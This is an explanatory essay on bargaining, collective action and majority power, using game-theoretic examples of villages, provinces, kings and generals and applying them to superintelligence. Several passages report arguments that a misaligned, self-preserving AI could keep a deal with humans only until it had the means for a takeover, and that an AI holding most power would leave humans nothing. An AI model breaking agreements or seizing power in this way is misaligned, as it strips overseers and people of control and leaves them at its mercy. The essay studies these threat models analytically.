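# Coordination and bargaining when one actor holds most of the power, and the case of superintelligence

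## What does it mean for one actor to hold a majority of power?

An actor holds a majority of power when it has more power than all other actors combined. This matters for bargaining because an agreement usually needs someone who can punish whoever breaks it.

Ten villages live near an armed band. Each village can field 10 fighters and the band has 60, so the band can overrun any one village, or any five that stand together. They make a truce in which the villages hand over some grain each autumn and the band stops raiding. If the band raids anyway, the villages can send 100 fighters against its 60. The band knows this, so it has a reason to keep the truce. If the band had 120 fighters, the villages could not punish a raid even if they all fought together, so the band would keep the same truce only as long as doing so suited it.

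With 60 of the 160 fighters in the valley, the band was by far the strongest single actor but did not have a majority. With 120 of 220, it does. If we assume that the larger side wins, which is not always true in war, the ten villages may lose to 60 fighters because they fail to organise, but they would lose to 120 even if they all fought together.

This case leads to two claims. The first is that an agreement can restrain its parties only if most of the available force backs it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this claim, arguing that deals between humans tend to work when no party has enough power to be sure of winning a fight. The second claim is that a superintelligence would itself hold the majority of power, so humans would gain little by bargaining with it. A superintelligence here means an AI system, or a group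 of systems acting as one, that is far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every task. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues bluntly that humans would lack the capabilities that make a party worth including in trade or treaties. The worry is mainly about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what humans want, because an AI that wanted humans to do well would not need a treaty to make it treat them well.

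One can accept the general claim but doubt the one about AI, for instance because intelligence may not turn into force as readily as the argument needs. The general claim is also open to doubt. The band might keep its truce because it cannot grow grain. And one example that Bengio and colleagues use, two countries with nuclear weapons, seems to require something weaker than a majority. Each country avoids war because the other could destroy it, and a country can have that ability even if it is much weaker in other respects. On their account, the arrangement ends when one side finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty.

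### The basic terms

*Power*, in the sense that matters for enforcing agreements, is the ability to prevail if a dispute is settled by force or by control of something vital, such as water or electricity. The band has power over a village even in a year when nobody fights. Social scientists usually define the word more broadly. The sociologist Max Weber, quoted in *Studying Power* on the website Who Rules America?, defined it as the chance of people to realise their own will even against the resistance of others. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl counted any case in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By Dahl's definition, a professor who can make a student read a book over the holidays has power, regardless of who would win a fight.

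*Enforcement* means making it worse for an actor to break an agreement than to keep it. For example, the villages burn the band's camp after a raid. This takes *collective action*, a joint effort that produces a shared benefit but that each participant would rather leave to the others. Burning the camp protects all ten villages, including one whose fighters stayed at home. It also takes *coordination*, which means each actor fits its actions to what the others are doing, as when the fighters agree to arrive on the same morning.

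*Leverage* is a party's ability to withhold something from the other side or impose losses on it. The villages have leverage if the band would go hungry without their harvest, or if the villagers could kill enough of the band to spoil its victory. A party can therefore have leverage without a majority of power, which is why the nuclear example above fits poorly with a strict majority rule.

The *disagreement point* is what each side ends up with if bargaining fails. For the villages, it is burnt fields and an empty granary. *Commitment* means binding oneself to a future action so that others can rely on it, as when the band's chief sends a son to live among the villagers as a hostage. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, which penalize going back on one's word, from hard ones, which remove the option, as when an invading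 army burns its boats. Without such a device, the parties may face a *commitment problem*, in which a promise is not believable because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. The paper gives the example of a driver waiting for a parking space who would let the drivers behind pass if they could prove they wouldn't take the space, but they have no way to prove it.

### Two reasons a strong group may fail to act

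Villages that could beat the band may still not do it, because of either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination problem, each village wants to act if the others do. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each village does better by holding back whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all acted. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers who each do better by confessing, although both would do better if both stayed silent.

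The table gives the payoff to one player. The stag hunt figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) and the others from Dafoe and colleagues. "Acting" means hunting the stag in the stag hunt and cooperating in the other game.

| | Stag hunt, partner acts | Stag hunt, partner holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, partner acts | Prisoner's dilemma, partner holds back |
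|---|---|---|---|---|
| You act | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| You hold back | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter who is sure the partner will hunt the stag should do the same, because a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. If the partner has only an even chance of turning up, hunting the stag is worth 2 on average, so the hare is the better choice. Doubt grows quickly as more participants are needed. If an attack needs all ten villages, and each village thinks every other one independently has an even chance of coming, it puts the chance that all nine others come at 1 in 512. Talking helps a good deal, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by following through.

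Talk alone doesn't solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does and whatever either has promised. The players could solve it if one of them could make a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does.

The villages' position shares features of both. They need seven villages to outnumber a band of 60, and marching is dangerous, so a village gains by marching only when exactly six others march. If fewer do, its fighters die for nothing, and if more do, its fighters weren't needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses this structure as a voter's dilemma. If every player knows what the rest will do, there are two stable outcomes, in which either nobody acts or just enough players do. If they know little about each other's plans, each may reason that its own effort will be either futile or unnecessary,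 and nobody acts. The villages can in principle solve this problem because together they have enough fighters to outnumber 60, but no solution would help them against a band of 120, which they don't have enough fighters to outnumber.

### No deal, a poor deal and a broken deal

People who call it hopeless to bargain with a far stronger party may have any of three outcomes in mind.

Holding a majority of power can mean that no agreement is possible, because no terms exist that both sides prefer to going without one. A band that can seize all the grain at no loss to itself has no reason to settle for half. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) derives the same result in a game-theoretic model of humans and AI. Suppose an AI needs nothing from humans, does not care about them and would lose nothing in a conflict. Every unit of resources it leaves to them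 then reduces what it can produce for its own goal, so it accepts no division that leaves them anything. But Mohseni grants that if the AI can get what it wants without taking what humans have, they lose nothing when bargaining fails.

In other cases an agreement is possible but leaves the weaker side barely better off than no agreement would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human welfare was 100 before advanced AI (the pre-AI baseline) and would be 60 if bargaining failed (the disagreement point), because the AI would outbid humans for land and energy. An AI with all the bargaining power need offer only slightly more than 60. Humans should accept 61, since the alternative is worse. Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, and it involves no violence or broken promises, yet it leaves humans 39 points below the baseline. Mohseni's main objection to the hope that mutual need will protect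 people is that bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point.

Finally, the parties may make a good agreement that the stronger one later breaks. Bengio and colleagues expect this of an AI that seeks to preserve itself and is useful to humans but cannot yet overpower them. A deal could benefit both sides, but it would probably last only until the AI had what it needed for a takeover. In the same way, the band with 60 fighters could sign the truce, recruit 60 more and then break it. If the villages see this coming, they may refuse the truce and attack while they can still win, even though both sides would have preferred a truce that lasted. Fear of a broken agreement can therefore prevent any agreement, and an outside observer would find this hard to distinguish from a failure to agree for other reasons.

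The distinction between broken promises and bad terms affects which evidence and remedies are relevant. A treaty that a great power kept for fifty years is evidence against the prediction that the strong break their word, but only weak evidence about whether its terms were good. A hostage or a binding contract helps when a promise might be broken, but not when a party's disagreement point (what it gets without a deal) is already terrible, unless it binds the stronger side to better terms before the balance of power shifts. Pessimists also differ in what they predict. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues mainly that AIs would have no reason to include humans in their agreements. If Bengio and colleagues are right instead, a deal with an AI is worth having for a period, however badly it ends.

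### Why power resists a single number

To say that one actor holds a majority of power is to assume that power can be added up. Fighters are easy to count, but most kinds of power are not. Dahl, who saw this problem early, measured the amount of A's power over B as the change A makes in the probability that B does something. If a student would read a certain book with probability 0.01, and with probability 0.99 once the professor threatens to fail him, the amount is 0.98. This works for one person and one act, but not for comparing different kinds of influence. Dahl could bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any answer about which of them had more power would be arbitrary. Nobody has a valid scale that combines how many people respond,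 what they do and how much the probability of their doing it changes.

Governments and scholars have tried to measure the power of states, with mixed results. According to The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009), such work exaggerated Soviet power for more than forty years and failed to predict how quickly the coalition would defeat Iraq in 1991. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley attributes part of the problem to gross indicators such as population and GDP, and recommends subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. That is probably an improvement, but it still measures resources, which are only a guide to who would prevail.

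Having one kind of power also doesn't reliably give an actor another. *Three Notions of “Power”*, by John Wentworth, contrasts the Chinese emperor Zhu Di with Kevin Systrom. Envoys obeyed Zhu Di, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Systrom sold Instagram for $1 billion but commanded 13 employees. Neither obedience nor money could secure what the farmer Benjamin Jesty knew in 1774, that cowpox protects against smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that year. Wentworth thinks that money comes close to a single scale where many people trade many things, but that the ability to get what one wants does not. He also thinks that highly capable agents would rely little on dominance. A commenter on the essay thought he had the point about dominance backwards, because defence, law and taxes depend on it. The commenter seems right when the question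 is who can enforce an agreement, since money is worth little to someone whose property nobody will defend.

The conversion problem is even harder with AI, which might be far ahead in information and speed while owning no weapons and little money. Bengio and colleagues note that a person with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent and unable to affect anything. They add that limiting an AI to an internet connection would restrict it less than it sounds, since human hackers can achieve a lot online and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. We can only estimate how much force a given lead in intelligence would provide, so nobody could say with confidence whether an AI near the halfway line held a majority of power. The claim about superintelligence is stronger where the supposed gap is enormous, because the answer may not depend on the choice of scale.

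### Who the dominant actor might be

The actor with a majority of power could be more than one machine. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats any number of AI instances as one AI if they all work toward the same end, and suggests that separate AIs might build a joint successor to represent their combined goals. The book considers it hard to predict whether one AI would come to dominate the rest. Several rival AIs might hold a majority together but not individually, and much would then depend on whether they cooperated against everyone else.

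The actor with most of the power could also be human. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, others will be bargaining with whoever controls it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the United States and China before either has superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow to a 20% chance of all of them, so both could gain from a promise to share. The promise would have to be binding, because the winner would no longer have that reason to share.

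As of December 2026, no known AI system, and no group that controls one, could prevail against everyone else combined. The best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs.

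## How can many weaker actors restrain a stronger one?

The strongest actor in a society usually has much less than a majority of power, so the others can restrain it if they combine. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or "by confederacy with others". The strongest man in a village has to sleep, and a few neighbours can probably overpower him even when he is awake. Hobbes concluded that because nobody is strong enough to be safe, everybody has a reason to strike first, and people with no common power over them live in a state of war.

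In a later chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argues that the number of allies a person needs depends on the enemy. A group is large enough when the enemy no longer thinks his odds are good enough to attack. But Hobbes also thought numbers were of little use without agreement, because a very few people who agree with each other can subdue a large group whose members each follow their own judgement.

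The philosopher David Hume applied similar reasoning to governments in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He was surprised that the few govern the many so easily, since "Force is always on the side of the governed", and concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's belief that the government is useful to them, and their beliefs about who has a right to power and property. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion", because they could have killed him.

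### Ten provinces and a king

Suppose a king with a strength of 30 rules ten provinces with a strength of 7 each. He has less than half of the country's total strength of 100. If the stronger side always wins, a revolt needs at least five provinces to succeed, because four have a combined strength of only 28, while five have 35.

The king takes 4 units of wealth from every province each year. Marching costs a province 1 unit if the revolt succeeds and 3 if it fails, because the king punishes rebels. The table shows the result for one province, compared with paying tribute and not marching. These numbers are invented.

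| Other provinces in revolt | This province joins | This province stays home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Exactly 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 4 |

As with the ten villages and the armed band, two outcomes are stable. In the first, every province obeys, and a lone rebel would lose 3. In the second, exactly five revolt, and the revolt would fail if any of them withdrew. The king, the armies and the tribute are the same in both cases, so which outcome occurs depends on what each province expects the others to do.

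No province gains by rebelling alone, but any five that trusted each other would gain by rebelling together. All ten might know this and still pay tribute for years, because none of them knows whether four others would join it.

### Why the many hold back

The bottom row of the table shows that a province also has a reason to free-ride. Once five other provinces are marching, it gets 4 by staying home and only 3 by joining, because it escapes the tribute either way. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about this kind of free-riding. Olson argued that people in a large group generally won't act on a common interest unless someone forces them to or gives them a separate reason. Many social scientists had assumed they would do so naturally.

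His argument depends on how much of the benefit each contributor gets back. Suppose one unit of effort produces benefits worth 5, shared equally across the group. In a group of four, a member who contributes gets back 1.25, which is more than the unit of effort put in. In a group of ten the member gets back 0.5, and in a group of a thousand 0.005. The effort is equally valuable to the group in all three cases, but members have a selfish reason to make it only in the group of four. Large groups are also harder to organise, and one person's absence is harder to notice.

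The provinces are better placed than a large population would be, since five of them can each be decisive. If the same 70 units of strength were split equally among ten million subjects, each would contribute 0.000007 units and could be almost certain that staying home would make no difference.

Olson's remedy was a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual took part. Suppose the victorious provinces fine every absentee 2. A province that stays home during a successful revolt then gets 2 instead of 4, while one that joins still gets 3. A revolt by all ten provinces therefore becomes stable.

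But someone has to collect the fine, and a province might prefer to leave that to the others as well. One answer is to penalise those who fail to collect. *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) mentions this as a way to understand why political rules hold. A society can maintain its rules without an outside enforcer if people punish anyone who breaks them and anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker, but everyone has to expect this pattern to continue.

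Olson's prediction is too pessimistic for many real groups. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a review of research on legal order, cite Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that keep their members from overusing shared resources without relying on a government to enforce the rules. They also cite experiments in which people punish bad behaviour even when they lose something by doing so. A revolt can therefore start with people who are angry enough to act without weighing what they personally stand to gain or lose. This probably reduces the free-rider problem without removing it, because most people will sacrifice only so much for a principle, and fighting a king takes large sacrifices.

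### How a hated ruler can command a majority

Punishing people who don't take part can also help the king. Suppose all ten provinces hate him and none thinks he has a right to rule. Hume doubted that fear alone could support a tyrant, because one man's bodily strength "can reach but a small way". Any further power, he wrote, must rest on our own opinion or on what we presume others' opinions to be. *Rule by fear* (1983), by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, explains how people's beliefs about each other's opinions could be enough to keep a tyrant in power.

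Three of the provinces are the coast, the valley and the hills. When the king orders the coast to pay its tribute, the coast would like to refuse, but it expects him to send the valley's soldiers to punish it. The valley doesn't want to fight for the king either, but it would march because it expects him to send the hills' soldiers against it if it refuses. The hills would march against the valley for the same reason, since they expect the other provinces, including the coast, to punish them if they refuse. Each province obeys because it expects the others to obey, and their obedience confirms that expectation, even if none of them is loyal to the king.

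In the earlier calculation, provinces that didn't rebel stayed home. If they obey the king and fight for him instead, a single rebel province's 7 faces the king's 30 plus 63 from the other nine. Five rebel provinces are no longer enough. Seven would lose, 49 to 51, and eight would win, 56 to 44. Even a king with no soldiers of his own could rule this way, and rebels would need six of the ten provinces to remove him.

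So a ruler who holds 30% of a country's strength, or almost none of it, can command a large majority of it. But the provinces supply most of the force that keeps them obedient, and he loses that force if they stop expecting one another to obey. Once the valley believes that the hills will refuse to march, it has less reason to march itself, and then the coast has less reason to pay.

The political scientist Ansell argues in *Donald Trump's Anti-Leviathan* that a would-be authoritarian is only one person, so he faces a coordination problem in keeping the support of elites. Ansell also notes that scholars of rebellion have stressed that revolts are unexpected and that they cascade. Kavka's mechanism would produce this pattern, since outsiders can observe obedience but not the expectations behind it.

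The mechanism better explains how a hated government survives than how it begins. A new ruler can't yet rely on each person expecting everyone else to obey, so he needs some supporters who follow him for another reason, such as pay, loyalty or a belief in his right to rule. Hume's view that fear comes second to opinion therefore seems right about the founding of a regime, even if Kavka is right that fear can later be the main thing sustaining it.

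### Wronging one group at a time

So far the king has treated all the provinces alike, which gives them a common grievance. A cleverer ruler can avoid that by treating them differently. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler chooses whether to violate a group's rights, and then A and B simultaneously decide whether to challenge him or acquiesce. If both challenge him, he loses power. If only one does, he stays in power and the violation stands, so he needs only one group's consent.

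Suppose the ruler seizes property from group A and leaves group B alone. A would challenge him if B did too. But B has lost nothing and a challenge would hurt it, so it does nothing. A can foresee this and gives in as well. The ruler may even share some of the property with B. This problem is harder than the provinces' original one, because every province wanted the same outcome and only needed to be sure the others would act, whereas B has no immediate reason to act.

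Repeated dealings can give B a reason to help A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group loses 3 when the ruler seizes its property and 1 when it joins the other group in challenging him. If B helps A, the ruler falls and his successor leaves both groups alone. If B stays home, A will never help B, and in each later year the ruler seizes property from one group or the other with equal probability. B then avoids losing 1 now but loses an average of 1.5 a year from next year on. B should therefore help if it gives a loss more than 40% of the weight it would give the same loss a year earlier. A group that expects to be around for a long time would easily meet this condition. Repetition makes mutual defence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is also stable for the ruler to keep robbing A every year with B's support.

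The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. B may be willing to defend A's rights but do nothing about the new tax on A because it regards the tax as lawful. Likewise, if six of the ten provinces think the king is within his rights, the four that disagree have a combined strength of 28 and lose. Weingast therefore concludes that limits on government must be self-enforcing, meaning that officials keep to them out of self-interest. They will do so if they expect citizens to recognise a violation and react together. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution that draws on his work, attributes the failure of democracies to leaders who doubt that citizens can or will unite against them. Leaders who have no such doubts don't attempt a violation, so observers see no revolt.

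Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s the Crown attacked its opponents, the Whigs, while the rival Tories largely acquiesced. When King James II turned on the Tories' interests too, leading members of both parties combined against him in 1688. Parliament afterwards listed in a Bill of Rights what a monarch must not do, which gave both parties the same violations to react to. The case is good evidence that agreeing on limits matters, but weaker evidence that the English could have removed James by themselves, because William of Orange arrived with a large Dutch army.

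A restraining coalition can also become a threat to its members. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (1997), de Figueiredo and Weingast ask what stops a national government from overwhelming its states, and what stops those states from free-riding on each other. Solving the second problem can worsen the first, because a central government strong enough to make every state contribute may be strong enough to ignore all of them. If ten victorious provinces set up a permanent army to collect fines from absentees, they will want to keep that army weaker than the provinces combined.

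### What public signals and laws add

With the fine on absentees in place, we can calculate how confident a province has to be before it joins. Suppose it thinks each of the other nine has the same independent chance of marching. Joining becomes the better choice once it puts that chance above about 44%. At 40%, it does better to stay out, because too often fewer than four others will march. At 50%, it does better to join. A fairly small change in what provinces believe about each other can therefore determine whether they all stay home or all revolt.

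Private information is often not enough to produce that change. Suppose each governor gets a secret letter proving that all the others hate the king. Each now knows that the others would like to rebel, but not whether they got letters too, so each may expect the others to still feel isolated and stay home. If someone reads the letter aloud at a meeting of all ten governors, each sees the others hear it, and its contents become *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. This is one reason rulers may ban a meeting even when everyone invited already knows what would be said.

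A leader might nevertheless want his supporters to meet, because letting them restrain him can help him win power. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who has to promise rewards to attract supporters but is tempted to withhold them once he has won. If each supporter deals with him separately, he can cheat them one at a time, and anyone who foresees this will be reluctant to join him. In this model, the leader does better if he organises his supporters into a court or council that can jointly judge his conduct and bring him down, because his promises then become believable and more people will fight for him.

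Law can help a whole population coordinate, as the council does for a ruler's supporters. Hadfield and Weingast describe legal order as a way to coordinate punishment by ordinary people, who can refuse to deal with an offender or damage his reputation. People will punish the same conduct only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. An institution that can state and revise that standard gives everyone the same signal. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, this works only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, stability and openness. They admit that they don't yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

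*Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2023) shows the value of a clear rule with a model of revolt. As with the ten provinces, a revolt succeeds only if the number of people who join exceeds the regime's strength. Joining has a cost, and a citizen who joins gains a personal reward for helping to reverse a bad policy but suffers an equal loss for helping to reverse a good one. If the reward is 0.5, the cost is 0.2 and the chance of success is 80%, a citizen who is certain that the ruler has broken the law expects a reward of 0.4 from joining, which is more than the cost. A citizen who is only 60% sure expects just 0.08 after subtracting the possible loss, which is less than the cost, and so stays home, even though both think the revolt is equally likely to succeed.

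Gitmez and colleagues use the model to explain why Muslim thinkers before the 18th century apparently wrote so little about institutions that would constrain rulers. Islamic law covered a wide range of public policy, including some taxes, so subjects could more easily tell when a ruler had broken it. On this account, the threat of revolt made other restraints less valuable. They cite a count in which violent incidents occurred every 7.4 years on average in the Caliphate between the 7th and 10th centuries, compared with every 16.7 years in Byzantium. The difference fits their argument, but it also fits a rival explanation they discuss, that rulers who relied on slave soldiers had less need to bargain with society and abused their power more often. Under either explanation, revolt seems to be a more destructive way to restrain a ruler than a council that can stop an abuse before anyone fights.

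The officials who enforce laws face the same incentives as everyone else. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021), by the economist Kaushik Basu, suggests that law may ultimately be nothing more than a *focal point*, something that leads people to expect the same behaviour from each other. A driver keeps to the speed limit for fear of the police, and the police punish speeding because they fear punishment if they don't. Kavka's tyranny has the same circular structure, except that people coordinate on the ruler's wishes rather than on a rule that can apply to the ruler too.

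Guimaraes and Sheedy ask how that second arrangement can survive when rulers would like to set the rule aside. In their model, rulers encourage people to invest by promising not to seize the proceeds. Once people have invested, the rulers would gain by breaking the promise. They can bind themselves only by sharing power with more people than they would later like. These extra members defend the existing arrangement, even if they don't care about investors, because they receive an income from it and might lose their place in an upheaval.

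Public announcements can also help a ruler divide his opponents. In another of Basu's examples, a million citizens want to overthrow a leader who can jail at most 100 of them. If he arrests rebels at random, each faces a tiny risk and all of them march. Instead, he announces that he will jail the 100 oldest people who join. The 100 oldest citizens are then certain to go to jail if they march, so they stay home. That puts the next 100 in the same position, and they stay home too. After 10,000 steps of this reasoning, nobody marches. Real crowds don't reason this far, and 100 elderly people who were willing to go to prison would make everyone else safe. But the example shows how a ruler who controls what people expect can deter many opponents with little force.

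### Where the majority comes from

A public signal, a shared law or a fine on absentees can help the provinces coordinate, but it doesn't add to the force in the country. The ten provinces have a combined strength of 70 whether or not they trust each other, and while they obey, the king can use some or all of it. Coordination can turn that strength against him, which is enough to defeat him because his own strength is 30. If his strength were 75, the provinces would lose even if they all marched, as the villages would against 120 fighters. They could try to arm themselves more heavily, but that would take resources and time as well as coordination.

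Human rulers seldom have 75 in this sense, because most of a king's strength is other people. If a seventh of his army deserted to the provinces, he would have about 64 and they would have about 81. Hume made this point about the emperor's guards. Even when a ruler has an overwhelming army, then, most of the total strength may belong to people who could turn against him.

Hobbes considered one ruler without this weakness, God. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, he explained that people set up governments by agreement because nobody could dominate all the rest by force. A man of "Power Irresistible", he wrote, would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit, without any agreement.

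## What changes when one actor has more than half the power?

The ten provinces can remove their king only if his strength is below 70, their combined total. In some models from economics and political science, almost everything changes for the other actors once one actor has more than half the power. In other models, where fighting is risky or uses up a lot of resources, much less changes.

### Four generals

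*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models people who compete for a fixed resource. A group's power is the sum of its members' power, and a group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can then eliminate the other survivors. This continues until the survivors form a self-enforcing coalition, in which no group has both the power and the incentive to eliminate the others. The members of this coalition share the resource in proportion to their power.

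Suppose four generals with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 control a country's tax revenue. The strongest has twice the power of the next strongest, but the other three have a combined power of 12, so they can eliminate him. They then split the revenue in proportion to their power and get 25%, 33% and 42%, compared with 14%, 18% and 23% if all four had shared it.

The strongest general would like to prevent this by recruiting some of the others. If the general with 5 joined him, they could eliminate the other two, 15 against 7, but the general with 5 would then be alone with a man who has 10. If the generals with 5 and 4 both joined him, their combined 9 would still be too little to restrain him afterwards. Everyone he approaches can work this out, so they all refuse.

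Once the three weaker generals have eliminated the strongest, their coalition is stable, because no two of them would join to eliminate the third. The generals with 3 and 4, for example, could eliminate the general with 5. But the general with 4 would then eliminate the general with 3, who therefore refuses to take part. The weaker partner in every other pair has the same reason to refuse.

Suppose the strongest general has a power of 13 instead. The other three together still have 12, so he eliminates them and keeps all the revenue, whereas with three fewer units of power he got none. If he has exactly 12, neither side can eliminate the other. None of the three will help him eliminate a rival, because he would then be stronger than the remaining two combined. All four therefore share the revenue, and he gets half.

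The strongest actor is therefore in danger when he couldn't win alone but could dominate any small coalition that accepted him. When four generals have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest keeps his place because the generals with 4 and 7 can restrain him together. Those three eliminate the general with 2. In another of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, the strongest person faces rivals with powers of 2, 10, 15 and 20. He belongs to the ruling coalition if he has 21, is outside it if he has 40, and rules alone if he has 48.

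The general with 10 has two ways out. He can try to reach 13 before the others act, or he can make himself weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people may want to give up some of their guns so that others will accept them as partners. If the general cut his power to 4.5 and could not rebuild it, he would rule with the generals who have 3 and 4 and get 39% of the revenue.

Eliminations also happen among actors of nearly equal power. If the ten provinces had slightly different strengths and removed their king, then in the model seven of them would eliminate the other three. A group of nearly equal members is self-enforcing only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15 or a later number in that series. Groups of four, five or six fail because their three strongest members hold a majority and can trust each other once they are alone. In a group of seven, three members are too few to win, and any larger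 subgroup would break up.

### Why no promise to share binds

The general with 5 might ask the strongest general to promise equal shares before joining him. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that such promises are not binding. In their example, two people with powers of 1 and 10 can't commit to dividing the resource equally, because whoever has the power at the time of the division will decide the shares. The person with 10 would lose nothing by breaking the promise, since everyone who might have punished him is gone.

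For the same reason, two people with unequal power are never a self-enforcing coalition when a simple majority is enough to win. If one has 5.1 and the other 5, the first can take everything. Adding a third person with 4 would change this, because either of the first two could then win with the third's help. The paper suggests this is a reason to expect more three-person juntas than two-person ones.

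We can see how much the assumption matters by comparing the model with a measure of voting power that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. If the generals join a coalition one at a time, one of them is pivotal, meaning that his arrival gives the coalition its majority. A general's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which he is pivotal. If agreements bind, we can read the index as a rough estimate of the share he could expect to negotiate, because a pivotal member can ask for something in return for joining.

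Four generals can join in 24 orders. When the strongest has 10, a majority is anything over 11. He isn't pivotal if he comes first, because 10 isn't a majority, or if he comes last, because the others already have 12. He is pivotal if he comes second or third, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so his index is 1/2. Each of the others is pivotal in 4 orders and has an index of 1/6. When the strongest has 13, he has a majority by himself and the others can't form one without him, so he is pivotal in all 24 orders.

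| Strongest general's power (the others total 12) | Who rules if promises don't bind | His share if promises don't bind | His Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The other three | 0 | 1/2 |
| 12 | All four | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 13 | He rules alone | 1 | 1 |

Binding agreements matter a great deal to the general when he has 10. He could credibly offer the general with 3 a third of the revenue, which is more than the 25% the others offer. When he has 13, binding agreements make no difference to anyone, because he needs no partner and has no reason to sign anything. So the weaker generals' position depends partly on whether people can make credible promises until one general has more than half the power, after which better contracts wouldn't help the weaker generals in either calculation.

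### When wealth is power

So far, the generals' armies have stayed the same size whoever gets the revenue, but in reality money can buy soldiers, so dividing wealth also divides power. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) studies this with *pillage games*, in which any coalition can rob a weaker one at no cost and with certain success. In the simplest version, a coalition's power is its total wealth, so a coalition with more than half of the wealth can take the rest.

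One division of wealth *dominates* another if the people who would gain from the change are stronger, under the existing division, than those who would lose. People who would neither gain nor lose stay neutral. Suppose three players hold 60%, 30% and 10%. A division that gives everything to the first player dominates this one, because the first player's 60% is more than the others' combined 40%. If they hold 40%, 35% and 25%, the two poorer players can rob the richest and take half each, because together they hold 60% and the richest holds only 40%.

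The *core* is the set of divisions of wealth that no other division dominates. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) shows that with three players, the core contains only the divisions in which one player has everything or two players have half each. When two players have half each, neither can rob the other, and the third player, who has nothing, can't rob either of them.

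The *stable set* is a less demanding idea. It is a set of divisions that meets two conditions: no division in the set dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it. With three players it contains nine divisions:

| Division of wealth | Number of versions | In the core? |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | Yes |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | Yes |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 3 | No |

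The last row is the only one in which everyone keeps something. The richest player has 50% and the other two have 50% between them, so neither side can rob the other. The two poorer players are equally strong, so neither can rob the other alone. The richest player could propose that one of them help rob the other, leaving the pair with 60% and 40%. Both would gain at first, which is why this division is outside the core. But the richest player would then have a majority and could take everything, so a partner who looks one step ahead would refuse.

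The protection disappears if the richest player has 51% instead of 50%. It also fails if the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, because the richest player has nothing to gain from a fight between the other two and stays out of it. The player with 30% can then take everything the poorest has.

Kerber and colleagues extend the game so that each player's power is their wealth plus a fixed strength. Suppose the total wealth is 1 and the players' fixed strengths are 4, 1 and 1. The two weaker players have a combined power of at most 3, even if they own everything, so the strongest can always rob them. The core, the set of divisions that no other division dominates, then contains only the division that gives the strongest player all the wealth. If the fixed strengths are 2, 2 and 2, any two players can always rob the third, and the core is empty. Redistributing wealth can therefore protect weaker players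 only if wealth makes up enough of their power.

### Letting an aggressor reach exactly half

In pillage games, the weak have something to gain from a rival who holds exactly half. Political scientists found a similar result for states. In a model by Niou and Ordeshook, a distribution of resources is stable only if one state holds exactly half of them. *Balance of Power and System Stability* summarises two kinds of stability from related work by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose. A system of states is stable if each state can guarantee its own survival, and *resource stable* if each can also keep what it has. Their chapter *Resource stability and the balance of power*, first published in 1989, covers the second kind.

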